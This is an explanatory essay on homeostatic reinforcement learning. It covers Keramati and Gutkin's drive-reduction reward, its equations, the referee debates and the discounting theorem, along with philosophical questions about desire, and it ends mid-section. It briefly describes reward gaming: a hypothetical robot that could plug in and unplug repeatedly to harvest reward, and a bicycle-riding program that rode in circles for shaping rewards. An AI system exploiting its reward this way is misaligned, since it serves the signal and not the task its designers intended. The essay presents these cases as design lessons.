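# Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning: Reward Computed from an Agent's Internal Variables, and Whether It Amounts to Desire

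## Reinforcement learning, homeostasis and the question about desire

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of how an animal or a machine could learn to look after its own needs. It combines two older ideas. Reinforcement learning is the study, mostly within computer science, of learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood glucose near particular levels. In the combined theory, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings those quantities closer to their proper levels. Keramati and Gutkin first published the best-known form of the theory in 2011 and developed it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Neuroscientists use it to model hunger and thirst, and some roboticists use it to build machines that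 manage their own energy. It also matters to philosophers because one theory of desire ties wanting something to learning from it as a reward.

A robot described in Riddle's (1999) lecture notes is a good test case for the question about desire. It has a camera and sonars, can move forward or turn left, and must learn to dock on a battery charger whenever its battery runs low. Any action that immediately connects it to the charger earns a reward of 100, and every other action earns 0. At first the robot blunders about, but after enough practice it drives to the charger from wherever it is. People would readily say that it wants to recharge, just as they say that a car wants petrol, though the robot, unlike the car, has learned to get what it needs. Whether it wants to recharge in any stricter sense depends on what the reward does inside the robot and where the reward comes from.

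### The parts of a learning model

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, here the robot's control program. The environment is everything that the agent acts on but cannot change at will. It often includes parts of the agent's own body, as Haas notes in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind. A state consists of the facts about the situation at one moment that matter for what to do next, here the robot's position, the direction it faces and the charge in its battery. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does, given what it observes.

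After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be zero or negative. By convention, theorists treat the reward as coming from the environment, even when a circuit inside the machine computes it. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which sometimes means passing up a small reward now for a larger one later. Theorists compare the two using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 90 if it is delayed by one step and 81 if it is delayed by two.

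The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Haas uses coffee to distinguish value from reward. Drinking coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee. Similarly, driving down the corridor has value for the robot because it leads to the charger, even though the driving itself isn't rewarding.

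Nobody tells the robot these values, so it has to estimate them, and it does so by correcting its own guesses. The correction depends on the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the commonest family of methods, temporal-difference learning, "received" includes the estimated value of the state that the agent has just reached:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

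Here $\delta$ is the prediction error, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $V(s)$ is the current estimate for the state that the agent has left and $V(s')$ is the estimate for the state it has reached. The agent then moves its old estimate some fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new evidence:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Suppose the battery is low, $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and all estimates start at 0. The robot stands on a mat directly in front of the charger, moves forward and docks, which ends the trip. The reward is 100 and the estimate for the mat was 0, so the error is 100 and the estimate rises to 50. On the next trip, the robot comes through a doorway one move short of the mat. Moving from the doorway to the mat earns no reward, but the mat now has an estimated value of 50, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45, and the estimate for the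 doorway rises to 22.5. When the robot docks this time, the error is 100 − 50 = 50, and the estimate for the mat rises to 75.

If the trips continue this way, the estimates settle at 100 for the mat and 90 for the doorway. The doorway has acquired value although the robot was never rewarded there, and a robot that picks the action leading to the highest value will now go through it instead of turning back. The errors are now zero. The robot still receives 100 each time it docks, but it expects the 100 and learns nothing more from it. Mammals show a similar difference between reward and the learning signal. Haas recounts how, in the mid-1990s, theorists and experimenters found that temporal-difference learning closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, which respond when things turn out better or worse than the animal expected.

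### Where the reward comes from

The updates work the same way whatever the 100 stands for. If a designer gave the robot a reward of 100 for driving into a wall, the same updates would train it to do so. Riddle allows that the reward function may be built into the robot or known only to an outside teacher, but in both cases a person has decided what to reward and by how much.

Her own example shows how much depends on the designer. The task is to dock when the battery is low, but the reward as she states it is 100 for any connection, whatever the battery's charge. If the robot could also unplug itself, it would collect the most reward by plugging in and unplugging all day with a full battery. The obvious fix is to give the 100 only when the battery is below, say, 20 percent. Standard reinforcement learning allows this, because the charge is already part of the state and a reward may depend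 on the state in any way the designer likes. But the designer must now choose both the size of the reward and the threshold, and the theory explains neither choice.

Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given. This is fine for an engineer, who uses the reward to specify a task, but it leaves a serious gap in an explanation of animal behavior. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". A video game awards points for shooting monsters, but animals in nature don't receive a score for each thing they do, and it is not obvious that they have a special channel that could receive one. An animal that eats an apple gets only its taste, which is a sensation like any other, and must somehow work out from that how good the apple was.

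Reward can't come from a fixed list of good tastes, because the value of a hamburger depends on whether the eater is hungry. This is a problem for the common answer that evolution set the reward function and made sweet tastes rewarding in themselves. Juechems and Summerfield do accept that animals have dedicated machinery for needs such as hunger and fatigue. Researchers using the standard models could overlook the problem for a long time because of how they run experiments. A monkey performs a task for sips of liquid, and the researcher ends the session once the monkey is no longer thirsty enough to continue. The monkey is therefore thirsty throughout, each sip has roughly the same value, and the researcher can treat the slow change in thirst as a nuisance. Outside the laboratory, an animal goes on acting after its thirst is satisfied.

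Keramati and Gutkin say that reinforcement learning leaves open how the brain constructs reward and how changes in the internal state affect behaviour. The internal state is the current values of the variables that the body regulates, such as glucose, temperature or the concentration of the blood. Haas, writing for philosophers, assumes only that minds assign reward to sensory observations somewhere below the level of the person's own thinking, and she stays agnostic about how. A theory of appetite has to explain how, and the obvious candidate from physiology is homeostasis.

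### Homeostasis and negative feedback

A household thermostat is the usual illustration of homeostasis. Someone sets it to 20 °C. When the room cools to 18 °C, the thermostat switches on the heating, and when the room is back at 20 °C, it switches the heating off. The 20 °C is the setpoint, the value that a system maintains or restores for a regulated variable. This is an example of negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers a response that counteracts it.

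The human body does much the same with its core temperature, which it keeps near 37 °C. When the temperature drops, shivering generates heat and the blood vessels near the skin narrow to retain it. When the temperature rises, sweat evaporates and carries heat away. This is an example of homeostasis, which means keeping internal variables near their setpoints despite disturbance and decay. Because of decay, a system that did nothing would drift from its setpoint even in unchanging surroundings, as when a body uses up its glucose or a robot drains its battery.

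Unlike reinforcement learning, feedback control therefore gives a reason why food should matter when glucose is below its setpoint and stop mattering when glucose returns to it. Feedback control could also run the battery robot without any reward. A programmer would write a rule that sends the robot to the charger along a stored route whenever its charge falls below 20 percent.

If somebody moves the charger, the rule still fires at 20 percent and the robot still drives to the old place. The feedback loop can't correct this because it detects that the charge is low, not why the trip failed. A thermostat avoids the problem because its switch is wired to a boiler, and turning on the boiler is all it has to do. Hunger has no such fixed connection to food. This is Keramati and Gutkin's main objection to the classical feedback models of the hypothalamus, the brain region that does much of the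 body's regulating. Those models can trigger a response such as "go eat", but they don't explain how that instruction becomes a strategy for getting food in a complicated, changing world.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, extend the objection to more sophisticated controllers that predict a disturbance before it comes. Most of these also lack an account of how an animal learns what it can consume and how to reach it. The paper explains that this problem is hard because an agent needs to control its internal state, but its actions mostly change the external one. Walking across a field uses up water, and helps with thirst only if there is a stream on the other side. The agent can therefore regulate itself only through its surroundings, which it has to learn about.

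### Joining the two

Homeostatic reinforcement learning combines reinforcement learning, which can learn to find a stream but doesn't explain why water is worth finding, with feedback control, which has the opposite problem. The setpoints determine the reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm learns which actions earn it. In Keramati and Gutkin's version, the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the distance between the internal state and the setpoint. This revives the psychologist Clark Hull's idea from the 1940s that rewards work by reducing drives. The designer of the battery robot no longer needs to pick the figure of 100 or a threshold of 20 percent. Charging a nearly empty battery until it is nearly full earns a large reward, topping up an almost full one earns a small reward, and plugging in at the setpoint earns nothing.

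Researchers are building versions of this idea into machines. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), named after interoception, the sensing of one's own bodily condition, describes learning systems whose reward depends on how good their internal states are. They include robots that balance their energy expenditure to keep running. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies the same definition of reward to agents that, in one condition, can observe a partner's internal state as well as their own. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines an agent's battery level and the time it has spent on its mission into a motivational signal. As the battery runs down, a penalty grows and suppresses wasteful behaviour. The paper compares this to a homeostatic deficit, but the signal adjusts how the agent learns and decides,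 which is a looser use of the idea than computing the reward itself from the deficit.

### Wanting to recharge

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so whether the battery robot has one depends on the theory. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, asks which of the things that usually accompany desire are part of its nature and which are only its normal consequences. Some theories treat the tendency to act as essential, some pleasure, and some the way desires open us to learning from reward. The action-based theory is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman called Nora desires tea. On this theory, she desires it because she is disposed to get herself some, and her good feelings and recurring thoughts about tea are side effects.

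As long as the charger stays in its usual place, the robot that follows a programmer's stored route and the robot that learned its route by reward look the same to an onlooker. Both are disposed to get themselves charged, so a simple action-based theory of desire has little reason to attribute a desire to one and not the other.

Timothy Schroeder's reward-based theory of desire, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly, holds that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward. An agent constitutes a thing as a reward when, because of the agent's organisation, representing that thing contributes to a signal that causes reward learning. By this standard, the programmed robot has no desire to recharge, since it does no reward learning. The robot that learns at least has roughly the right sort of signal. It presumably feels nothing when it docks, but that does not obviously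 matter. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the reward signal in his theory as separable from pleasure.

That is only a first look, and three questions need answers before we can reach a conclusion. One is how exactly a homeostatic model computes its reward, and how well the result fits the appetites of real animals. A model can easily make food worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, but it could still get most of the details of hunger and thirst wrong.

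Another question is in what sense the reward is internal to the agent. The battery meter is inside the robot's casing, and the robot needs the charge to keep working. But somebody had to choose the setpoint, and reinforcement learning usually treats the reward, by convention, as outside the agent, wherever it is computed.

The last question is whether learning from such a reward amounts to desire. Even a philosopher who accepts the reward-based theory of desire has to decide whether the reading on a robot's battery meter represents anything to the robot. If it does, the philosopher must also decide whether the robot desires to be charged, to have the meter read high, or only to lower the number from which its reward is computed.

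## Reward defined as the reduction of a drive

Hull set out his theory of drives in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). As Yoshida and colleagues restate it, an animal has a need when its internal state departs from the best level, and a drive is the process that turns the need into motivation. Whatever reduces the drive rewards the behaviour that led to it. If a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, it will press again because the pellet made it less hungry.

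Drive reduction was the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, stresses its negative view of reward. Drive theorists typically thought of hunger, thirst and drug withdrawal as unpleasant states that push an animal to act, and they thought of reward as relief from those states, so food was good only because it relieved hunger.

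### The objections to Hull

Keramati and Gutkin try to answer three objections to Hull. First, animals often act when they have no deficit, and so no drive to reduce, for example by eating before their energy has run down. Second, money, or a light that signals food, can reward behaviour although it reduces no bodily need. Third, food infused into a vein reduces a need but doesn't reward the animal. Answering the first objection requires further assumptions about how the animal weighs the future, and answering the third requires assumptions about how it judges food by taste. The second can be answered with ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

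Berridge considers another finding perhaps the most damaging of all to drive theories. In the 1960s, researchers placed electrodes in rats' brains, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus, and found that the rats would work to turn on the current. When the experimenters turned on the same current themselves, it often made the rats eat, drink or mate. According to Hull, current that makes a rat hungrier should be punishing, and rewarding current should stop the rat from eating.

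Keramati and Gutkin's model has the same problem if the current increases the drive. A defender could say that the current bypasses the drive and sets off the dopamine signal. This is plausible, because stimulation at the electrode sites also activated dopamine systems indirectly. It would explain why the rats work for the current, but not why the current makes them eat.

### How a light or a coin becomes rewarding

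Temporal-difference learning passes value back from a reward to whatever predicts it, as it did from the charger to the doorway for the battery robot. Suppose a rat is equally hungry every morning, and a light comes on one step before it gets a pellet that gives a reward of 2.82 (calculated from the equations below). Over many mornings, the estimated value of the light approaches 2.82, although the light does not change the rat's glucose.

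If a lever turns on the light, the rat will learn to press it, even though pressing doesn't reduce the drive. A coin could acquire value in the same way from the bread it buys.

This answers the objection well, but it isn't evidence for the drive, because temporal-difference learning would pass value back to the light from any reward, including the arbitrary 100 that the robot gets for docking. In the first version of their 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin claimed to be rescuing Hull. They withdrew the claim after a referee for the journal eLife asked whether they really believed that the history of psychology would have been different if Hull had known about reinforcement learning.

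The model does better than Hull's theory on a related finding. According to Berridge, rats typically don't eat more when they return to a place where they used to be hungry, although on Hull's theory the place should revive the drive. In the model, a place where the rat was hungry and never ate predicts no fall in the drive, so it gains no positive value. But Berridge also reports that a food signal the rat learned while eating in a hungry state can later make it eat when it is no longer hungry. This is harder for the model to explain, because eating at the setpoint gives zero or negative reward.

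If the rat is only half as hungry one morning, the pellet is worth 2.20 and the light's stored value of 2.82 is too high. Keramati and Gutkin deal with this by including the internal state in the state the animal learns about, so the same light has separate values at food deficits of 10 and 5. This makes the number of states very large. A maze with 100 positions, ten levels of food and ten levels of water has 10,000.

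Keramati and Gutkin concede in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) that this makes learning "rather impossible in practice". They suggest an approximation that exploits the fact that where the animal ends up next depends on where it is now, not on how hungry it is.

### From internal state to reward

The model treats the internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. If the only variables are food and water, the space is a plane. Suppose the setpoint is 50 units of each, and the animal has 40 units of food and 50 of water. Its internal state is the point (40, 50), which is 10 units below the setpoint for food and at the setpoint for water.

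The drive turns this position into a single number:

$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

Here $H_t$ is the internal state at time $t$, $h_{i,t}$ is the current value of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its setpoint, and $N$ is the number of variables. The drive is the $m$-th root of the sum of each variable's absolute distance from its setpoint raised to the power $n$. It is zero at the setpoint and grows in every direction away from it, so both too much food and too little raise it.

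An outcome changes the internal state by some amount $K_t$, which has one entry for each variable. One unit of food is (1, 0). The reward is the drive before the outcome minus the drive after it:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

If the outcome takes the animal further from its setpoint, the reward is negative, which is how the model represents punishment.

Hull's drive pushes the animal to act, whereas the drive in these equations is only used to compute the reward. Keramati and Gutkin told the referees that, after learning, the learned value of a response produces that response. Nothing in the equations implies that a high drive feels bad.

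In the published 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin mistakenly say that the drive is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance when $m = n = 1$. Those exponents give the sum of the absolute deviations. An animal short of 10 units of food and 10 of water would have a drive of 20, while the straight-line distance is about 14.1. With more than one variable, the Euclidean distance requires $m = n = 2$, which is what the 2011 paper has. The revised manuscript of the 2014 paper also has a 2, so the error was probably introduced later.

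### What the exponents do

Keramati and Gutkin claim that the reward has four properties when $n > m > 1$. It increases with the dose and with deprivation, decreases when an unrelated need grows, and makes the animal risk-averse. Their equations for these properties describe an animal that stays below its setpoint.

When $m = 3$ and $n = 4$, an animal with a food deficit of 10 and no other need has a drive of $\sqrt[3]{10^4}$, or about 21.54. One unit of food reduces the deficit to 9 and the drive to about 18.72, so the reward is about 2.82. The table gives the reward for this case and three others, using these exponents and simpler ones. The rows are on different scales, so rewards can be compared only within a row.

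| Exponents | One unit, food deficit 10 | One unit, food deficit 5 | One unit, food and water deficits both 10 | Two units, food deficit 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $m=1, n=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $m=2, n=2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| $m=1, n=2$ | 19 | 9 | 19 | 36 |
| $m=3, n=4$ | 2.82 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 5.54 |

The effect of dose appears in every row. Two units of food are always worth more than one, provided that the animal doesn't overshoot, and this holds for any positive exponents. As evidence, Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which a rat must press a lever more times for each successive reward. The point at which the rat gives up, called its breakpoint, is higher when the rewards are bigger. This is a weak test, since almost any sensible theory of reward would pass it.

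Explaining the effect of deprivation requires a stricter condition, that $n$ be greater than $m$, so that the drive gets steeper further from the setpoint. With $m = 3$ and $n = 4$, a unit of food is worth 2.82 at a deficit of 10 and 2.20 at a deficit of 5. If the drive were the Euclidean distance and food were the only need, a unit of food would be worth 1 to both a starving rat and a slightly hungry one. Euclidean distance, the most natural measure, therefore fails to explain the effect that motivated the theory. The animal evidence again comes from the breakpoint, which Hodos used in 1961 to show that rats work harder for food when they are more deprived.

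The order of the exponents is easy to get wrong because papers state it differently. The 2011 paper uses the same equation but gives the condition as $m > n > 2$. With $m = 4$ and $n = 3$, a unit of food would give a reward of about 0.43 at a deficit of 10 and 0.52 at a deficit of 5, so food would become less rewarding as the animal got hungrier. Yoshida and colleagues also write $m > n > 1$, but they swap the letters in the equation, so their condition agrees with the 2014 paper's.

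Risk aversion follows from the same inequality as the effect of deprivation. The second unit of food an animal eats at a deficit of 10 is the first unit it would eat at a deficit of 9. If food is worth less to a less hungry animal, the second unit must be worth less than the first. In the example, the two units are worth 2.82 and 2.72, or 5.54 together. A gamble with an even chance of two units or nothing is therefore worth 2.77 on average, slightly less than one unit for certain. At a deficit of 2 the difference is larger, with 1.52 for the certain unit and 1.26 for the gamble.

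Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments. On average, both provided just enough energy to replace what the agent used, but one was riskier. The agent learned to prefer the safer compartment because occasional large deviations reduced its reward more than frequent small ones. The 2014 paper cites no animal experiment for this preference, only an economics textbook on the link between diminishing value and risk aversion.

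The 2014 paper says that the model doesn't explain why people treat risks differently when they face gains and losses. Yoshida and colleagues, however, say that it produces loss aversion and fits Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. The arithmetic supports part of this. At a food deficit of 10, losing a unit raises the drive by about 2.92, while gaining one lowers it by 2.82. But according to prospect theory, people also often gamble to avoid a loss, whereas an agent with this drive would rather take a certain small loss than a gamble with the same average.

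### Competing needs

If the animal is short of 10 units of water as well as 10 of food, a unit of food is worth 1.65 instead of 2.82, because the thirst remains and makes up much of the total under the root. This effect requires $m > 1$. With $m = 1$, the contributions of the two needs add up, and the water deficit cancels out when we subtract the drive after eating from the drive before it, as the third row of the table shows.

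The competition is severe when the needs are unequal. With a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 5, a unit of food gives a reward of about 2.69 and a unit of water about 0.26. That unit of water would give 2.20 if the animal weren't hungry. The larger need therefore dominates until the animal has partly met it.

The 2011 paper compares food and water to what economists call complementary goods, such as coffee and cake, each of which is worth more when you also have the other. In the example, when both deficits are 10, a unit of food and a unit of water are worth 1.65 each on their own but about 3.56 together.

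The evidence here is more informative than the evidence about dose. Keramati and Gutkin cite a review of experiments in which thirst weakened rats' responses for food and hunger weakened their responses for water. Thirst weakened the responses for food even during extinction, when the experimenters had stopped delivering it, so the difficulty of swallowing dry food while thirsty can't be the whole explanation. Calcium deprivation similarly reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

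Their other example, that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, is less helpful because the model applies only to rewards that have a corresponding regulated variable, which, as one referee pointed out, leaves out sexual reward. The 2014 paper also misprints the sign in the inequality for competing needs, which implies that an unrelated need makes food more rewarding. Its text and the 2011 paper both describe the effect correctly.

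### The multiplicative rule

Earlier models used a simpler rule to make food worth more to a hungry animal. They calculated the reward by multiplying the amount of food by the level of deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that such a rule approximates their own. For a small amount of food, the drive falls by roughly its slope times the amount. At a deficit of 10, with $m = 3$ and $n = 4$, the slope is about 2.87, close to the exact reward of 2.82 for one unit. The slope is strictly proportional to the deficit only when food is the sole need and $n$ is twice $m$.

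The approximation breaks down for large amounts, and Keramati and Gutkin propose using such amounts to test the two rules. The table compares the rewards for an animal with a food deficit of only 1 under the drive equation and under a multiplicative rule with the same initial slope.

| Units of food | Drive reduction | Multiplicative rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
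| 2 | 0.00 | 2.67 |
| 3 | −1.52 | 4.00 |

Reward always rises with the amount of food under the multiplicative rule, but under the drive equation it follows an inverted U that peaks when the food exactly fills the deficit. If the animal is 1 unit below its setpoint, eating 2 units leaves it 1 unit above, so the drive is unchanged and the reward is zero. Eating 3 units leaves it 2 units above and raises the drive from 1 to about 2.52, so the reward is about −1.52.

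An experiment to test the inverted U would have to make the animal take in the whole amount. Otherwise it could stop eating at the setpoint, and the value of a larger portion would level off instead of falling. Under a multiplicative rule, the value would also level off if deprivation were updated after every bite, so the test works best with a single large outcome that the animal can't divide. Keramati and Gutkin predict the inverted U but report no experiment of this kind.

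They add that the multiplicative models can't explain risk aversion or the effect of competing needs. This is an advantage of the drive equation, though it depends on choosing suitable exponents.

### The complaint about free parameters

The referees objected to that freedom. eLife first rejected the paper, then accepted a revised version after an appeal. In the first round, one referee said that the quantitative results seemed to come from "fine tuning of unconstrained parameters", and doubted that anyone could falsify the theory. Another objected that $m$, $n$ and the discount factor were arbitrary, and thought that adding ad hoc parameters undermined the paper's claim that the theory is normative, meaning that it derives behaviour from what would be best for the animal.

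Keramati and Gutkin replied that they had set the parameters using the first part of each dataset and used the same values to predict the rest. In one experiment, rats received alcohol injections that lowered their body temperature. Keramati and Gutkin fitted the model to the eight training days and predicted what happened when the injections stopped and later resumed. In another experiment, on thirsty pigeons, they fitted the model to the results on what rewarded the birds and predicted the results on what satisfied their thirst. They used different values for the two experiments, which they thought unsurprising because the species were different. They also said that the main patterns hold for a wide range of values.

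This is a reasonable defence of the individual simulations, but it doesn't show that the exponents have any particular values. The referee had hoped to see parameters from one dataset reproduce another without further fitting. The four properties are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the condition on the exponents to obtain them. They couldn't choose every property independently, though. If a drive function for a single need makes food more rewarding with every increase in deprivation, it also makes the animal averse to risk. An animal that valued food more when hungrier but preferred to gamble on how much it got would therefore be a problem for the model whatever the exponents.

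Keramati and Gutkin responded to the doubt about falsifiability by adding a list of five predictions, including the inverted U. Another is about an animal that presses a lever for 1 gram of food during the first hour and only 0.125 grams during the second. In a classical feedback model, the animal switches straight from a low, steady rate of pressing to a high one. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent still expects 1 gram, so it waits as long as usual before pressing. When it gets too little, it presses in a rapid burst to make up the difference, then settles at a lower rate.

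The equation also adds up deviations in food, water and temperature without weighting them, which the referees didn't mention. The reward therefore depends on the units of measurement. For the animal that is short of 10 units each of food and water, halving the size of the water unit raises the water deficit to 20 and lowers the reward for a unit of food from 1.65 to about 0.38, although nothing in the animal's body has changed. Anyone who applies the model to real variables has to choose how many degrees of temperature count as much as a gram of glucose.

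Experiments could narrow down the exponents. When an animal has only one need, the reward depends only on the ratio of $n$ to $m$, so 3 and 4 give the same results as 6 and 8. Measuring how the value of food changes with hunger would give the ratio, and measuring how much thirst reduces that value would help to separate the two numbers. Yoshida and colleagues mention an argument by Hulme and others that the properties of the drive function are compatible with curves relating an animal's condition to its probability of survival. If biologists could measure such a curve for a species, it would constrain both the exponents and the weights without relying on the animal's choices.

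## Whether seeking this reward is the same as keeping the body stable

The drive equation gives the reward for a single outcome, but a reward that looks sensible for one outcome can encourage tricks over the long run, as when the battery robot plugs in and unplugs all day. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent rewarded for becoming less hungry doesn't benefit from a similar trick, such as starving itself so that the next meal brings more reward, provided that it discounts future rewards.

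### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, if the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1, the policy that maximises an agent's total discounted reward also minimises its total drive over time, discounted in the same way. Keramati and Gutkin first stated this in 2011 and concluded that maximising reward is only a means to the more basic objective of homeostasis.

To prove it, write $D_0$ for the drive at the start, $D_1$ for the drive after one step, and so on. The reward for each step is the amount by which the drive falls, so over three steps the total reward is

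$$R=(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)$$

Here $D_1$ appears twice. The first step subtracts it and the second adds it back, multiplied by $\gamma$, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. In the same way, $D_2$ leaves $-(1-\gamma)\gamma D_2$. If the path ends at the setpoint, the last drive is zero, and for a path of any length we get

$$R=D_0-(1-\gamma)\left(D_1+\gamma D_2+\gamma^2D_3+\dots\right)$$

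The sum in brackets is the total discounted drive. The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, and $1-\gamma$ is positive, so it can get more reward only by making this sum smaller. When outcomes are random, the same relation holds between the expected reward and the expected sum, because the equation holds for every path.

As a check on the result, the table shows two ways for an animal to get from a drive of 4 to a drive of 0. The animal has one need, and its drive equals its distance from the setpoint.

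| Drive at each point | Reward for each step | Discounted later drives, $\gamma=0.9$ | Total reward, $\gamma=0.9$ | Total reward, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4, 6, 2, 0 | −2, 4, 2 | 7.8 | 3.22 | 4 |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the direct path earns more. The totals match the formula, which gives 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 for the direct path and 4 − 0.1 × 7.8 = 3.22 for the other.

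The proof doesn't use the exponents $m$ and $n$, or even the fact that the drive is a distance. It would also work if $D$ were the robot's distance from a wall, and the theorem would then imply that the robot stays close to the wall. So the theorem is no evidence for any particular drive function.

### Paths that end somewhere else

Keramati and Gutkin's proof compares only paths that end at the setpoint, and Yoshida and colleagues keep this restriction when they restate the theorem. If a path of $w$ steps ends with some drive $D_w$ left over, the total reward has an extra term:

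$$R=D_0-(1-\gamma)\left(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{w-1}D_w\right)-\gamma^wD_w$$

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and everything stops after three steps. An agent whose drive goes 4, 0, 0, 3 has a total discounted drive of 2.43, much better than the 4.61 of an agent whose drive goes 4, 2, 2, 1. But it earns a total discounted reward of only 1.57, against 2.81. The extra term is exactly the penalty for staying at the final drive forever, so the agent that ends at 3 is penalized as if its hunger continued forever, even though everything stops after three steps.

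The problem goes away if the path never ends. As $w$ grows, $\gamma^w$ shrinks towards zero, and the extra term vanishes as long as the drive can't grow without limit. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, prove the theorem for this case in continuous time. Integration by parts gives

$$V=D_0+\ln(\gamma)\,J$$

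where $V$ is the total discounted reward and $J$ is the total discounted drive. Since $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative when $\gamma$ is below 1, the policy with the highest $V$ again has the lowest $J$. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) uses the same proof.

Laurencon and colleagues wanted a continuous version of the 2011 model partly because its discount factor applies per action rather than per unit of time, so a delay of a minute and a delay of a day could have the same effect. They also object that it leaves out decay, so an agent only has to reach its setpoint once and can then rest forever.

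The theorem depends on counting every change in the drive, including changes caused by decay. Suppose an agent gets 1 unit hungrier on each step and can eat its way back to the setpoint on any step, with $m=3$, $n=4$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If the reward counts only the drop in drive from eating, then eating on every step earns 1 each time, for a discounted total of 10. Eating on every fourth step earns 6.35 each time, for a discounted total of about 13.5, so the agent does better by letting itself get hungry between meals. If getting hungrier also counts, as a negative reward, then eating on every step earns 0 and eating on every fourth step earns a total of about −2. Laurencon and colleagues count both, since they define the reward as the rate at which the drive falls, whatever the cause.

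### Why the reward needs discounting

When $\gamma$ is 1, the middle of the formula disappears and the total reward is $D_0-D_w$, the starting drive minus the final one. Both paths in the table earn 4, although one takes the animal further from its setpoint before bringing it back. An agent that doesn't discount has no reason to avoid the detour, because it can always make up for a punishment later. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable.

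Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an hour's walk in the hills, adapted from a referee's suggestion. Height stands for drive, and the walker wants to keep the total height along the route as low as possible. If earlier heights count for more than later ones, the walker should go straight down, stay at the bottom as long as possible and climb to the pickup point at the end. They add that if all heights count equally, the total depends only on where the walk starts and finishes.

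This last step is a mistake. The sum of the changes in drive depends only on the endpoints, but the sum of the drives themselves also depends on the path between them. In the table, the drives after the start add up to 2 on the direct path and 8 on the detour, without discounting. An agent that received minus its drive as a reward on each step would therefore prefer the direct path even with $\gamma=1$, at least when the path is finite. Discounting is needed for stability here only because Keramati and Gutkin chose to reward changes in the drive.

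One of the eLife referees similarly complained that the argument seems to explain "a problem that only arises in the proposed formalism", and thought it much more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin accepted that there are other reasons to discount and withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation, but said they had found no other formal one.

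They also say that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by one plus some multiple of its delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, a detour that made no difference to the undiscounted total does lower the total reward, but maximizing discounted reward is no longer exactly equivalent to minimizing discounted drive. Suppose the weights on successive steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Leaving out the starting value, a drive that goes 4, 3, 0, 0 has a discounted total of 3, and one that goes 4, 1, 5, 0 has a discounted total of 3.5. The discounted rewards add up to 2.5 for the first path and about 2.67 for the second, so the agent would choose the path with more drive. Exponential discounting avoids this because each weight is the same fraction of the one before.

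Even with exponential discounting, a patient agent gains little from taking the direct path. The difference between the two paths in the table is 0.58 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 but only 0.06 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The direct path still ranks higher, but an agent learning from noisy experience could easily miss such a small difference.

Discounting leads to a testable prediction. An animal that has to take two outcomes, one that lowers its drive and one that raises it by the same amount, should start with the one that lowers it. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a starting drive of 4, going to 2 and back earns a discounted reward of 0.2, while going to 6 and back earns −0.2.

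### Drive reduction as a shaping reward

A result from computer science explains why the theorem holds and why it needs discounting. Engineers often give a learner extra rewards on the way to a goal that it would otherwise take too long to find. This practice, called shaping, easily goes wrong. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program learning to ride a bicycle whenever it rode towards the goal, but didn't punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

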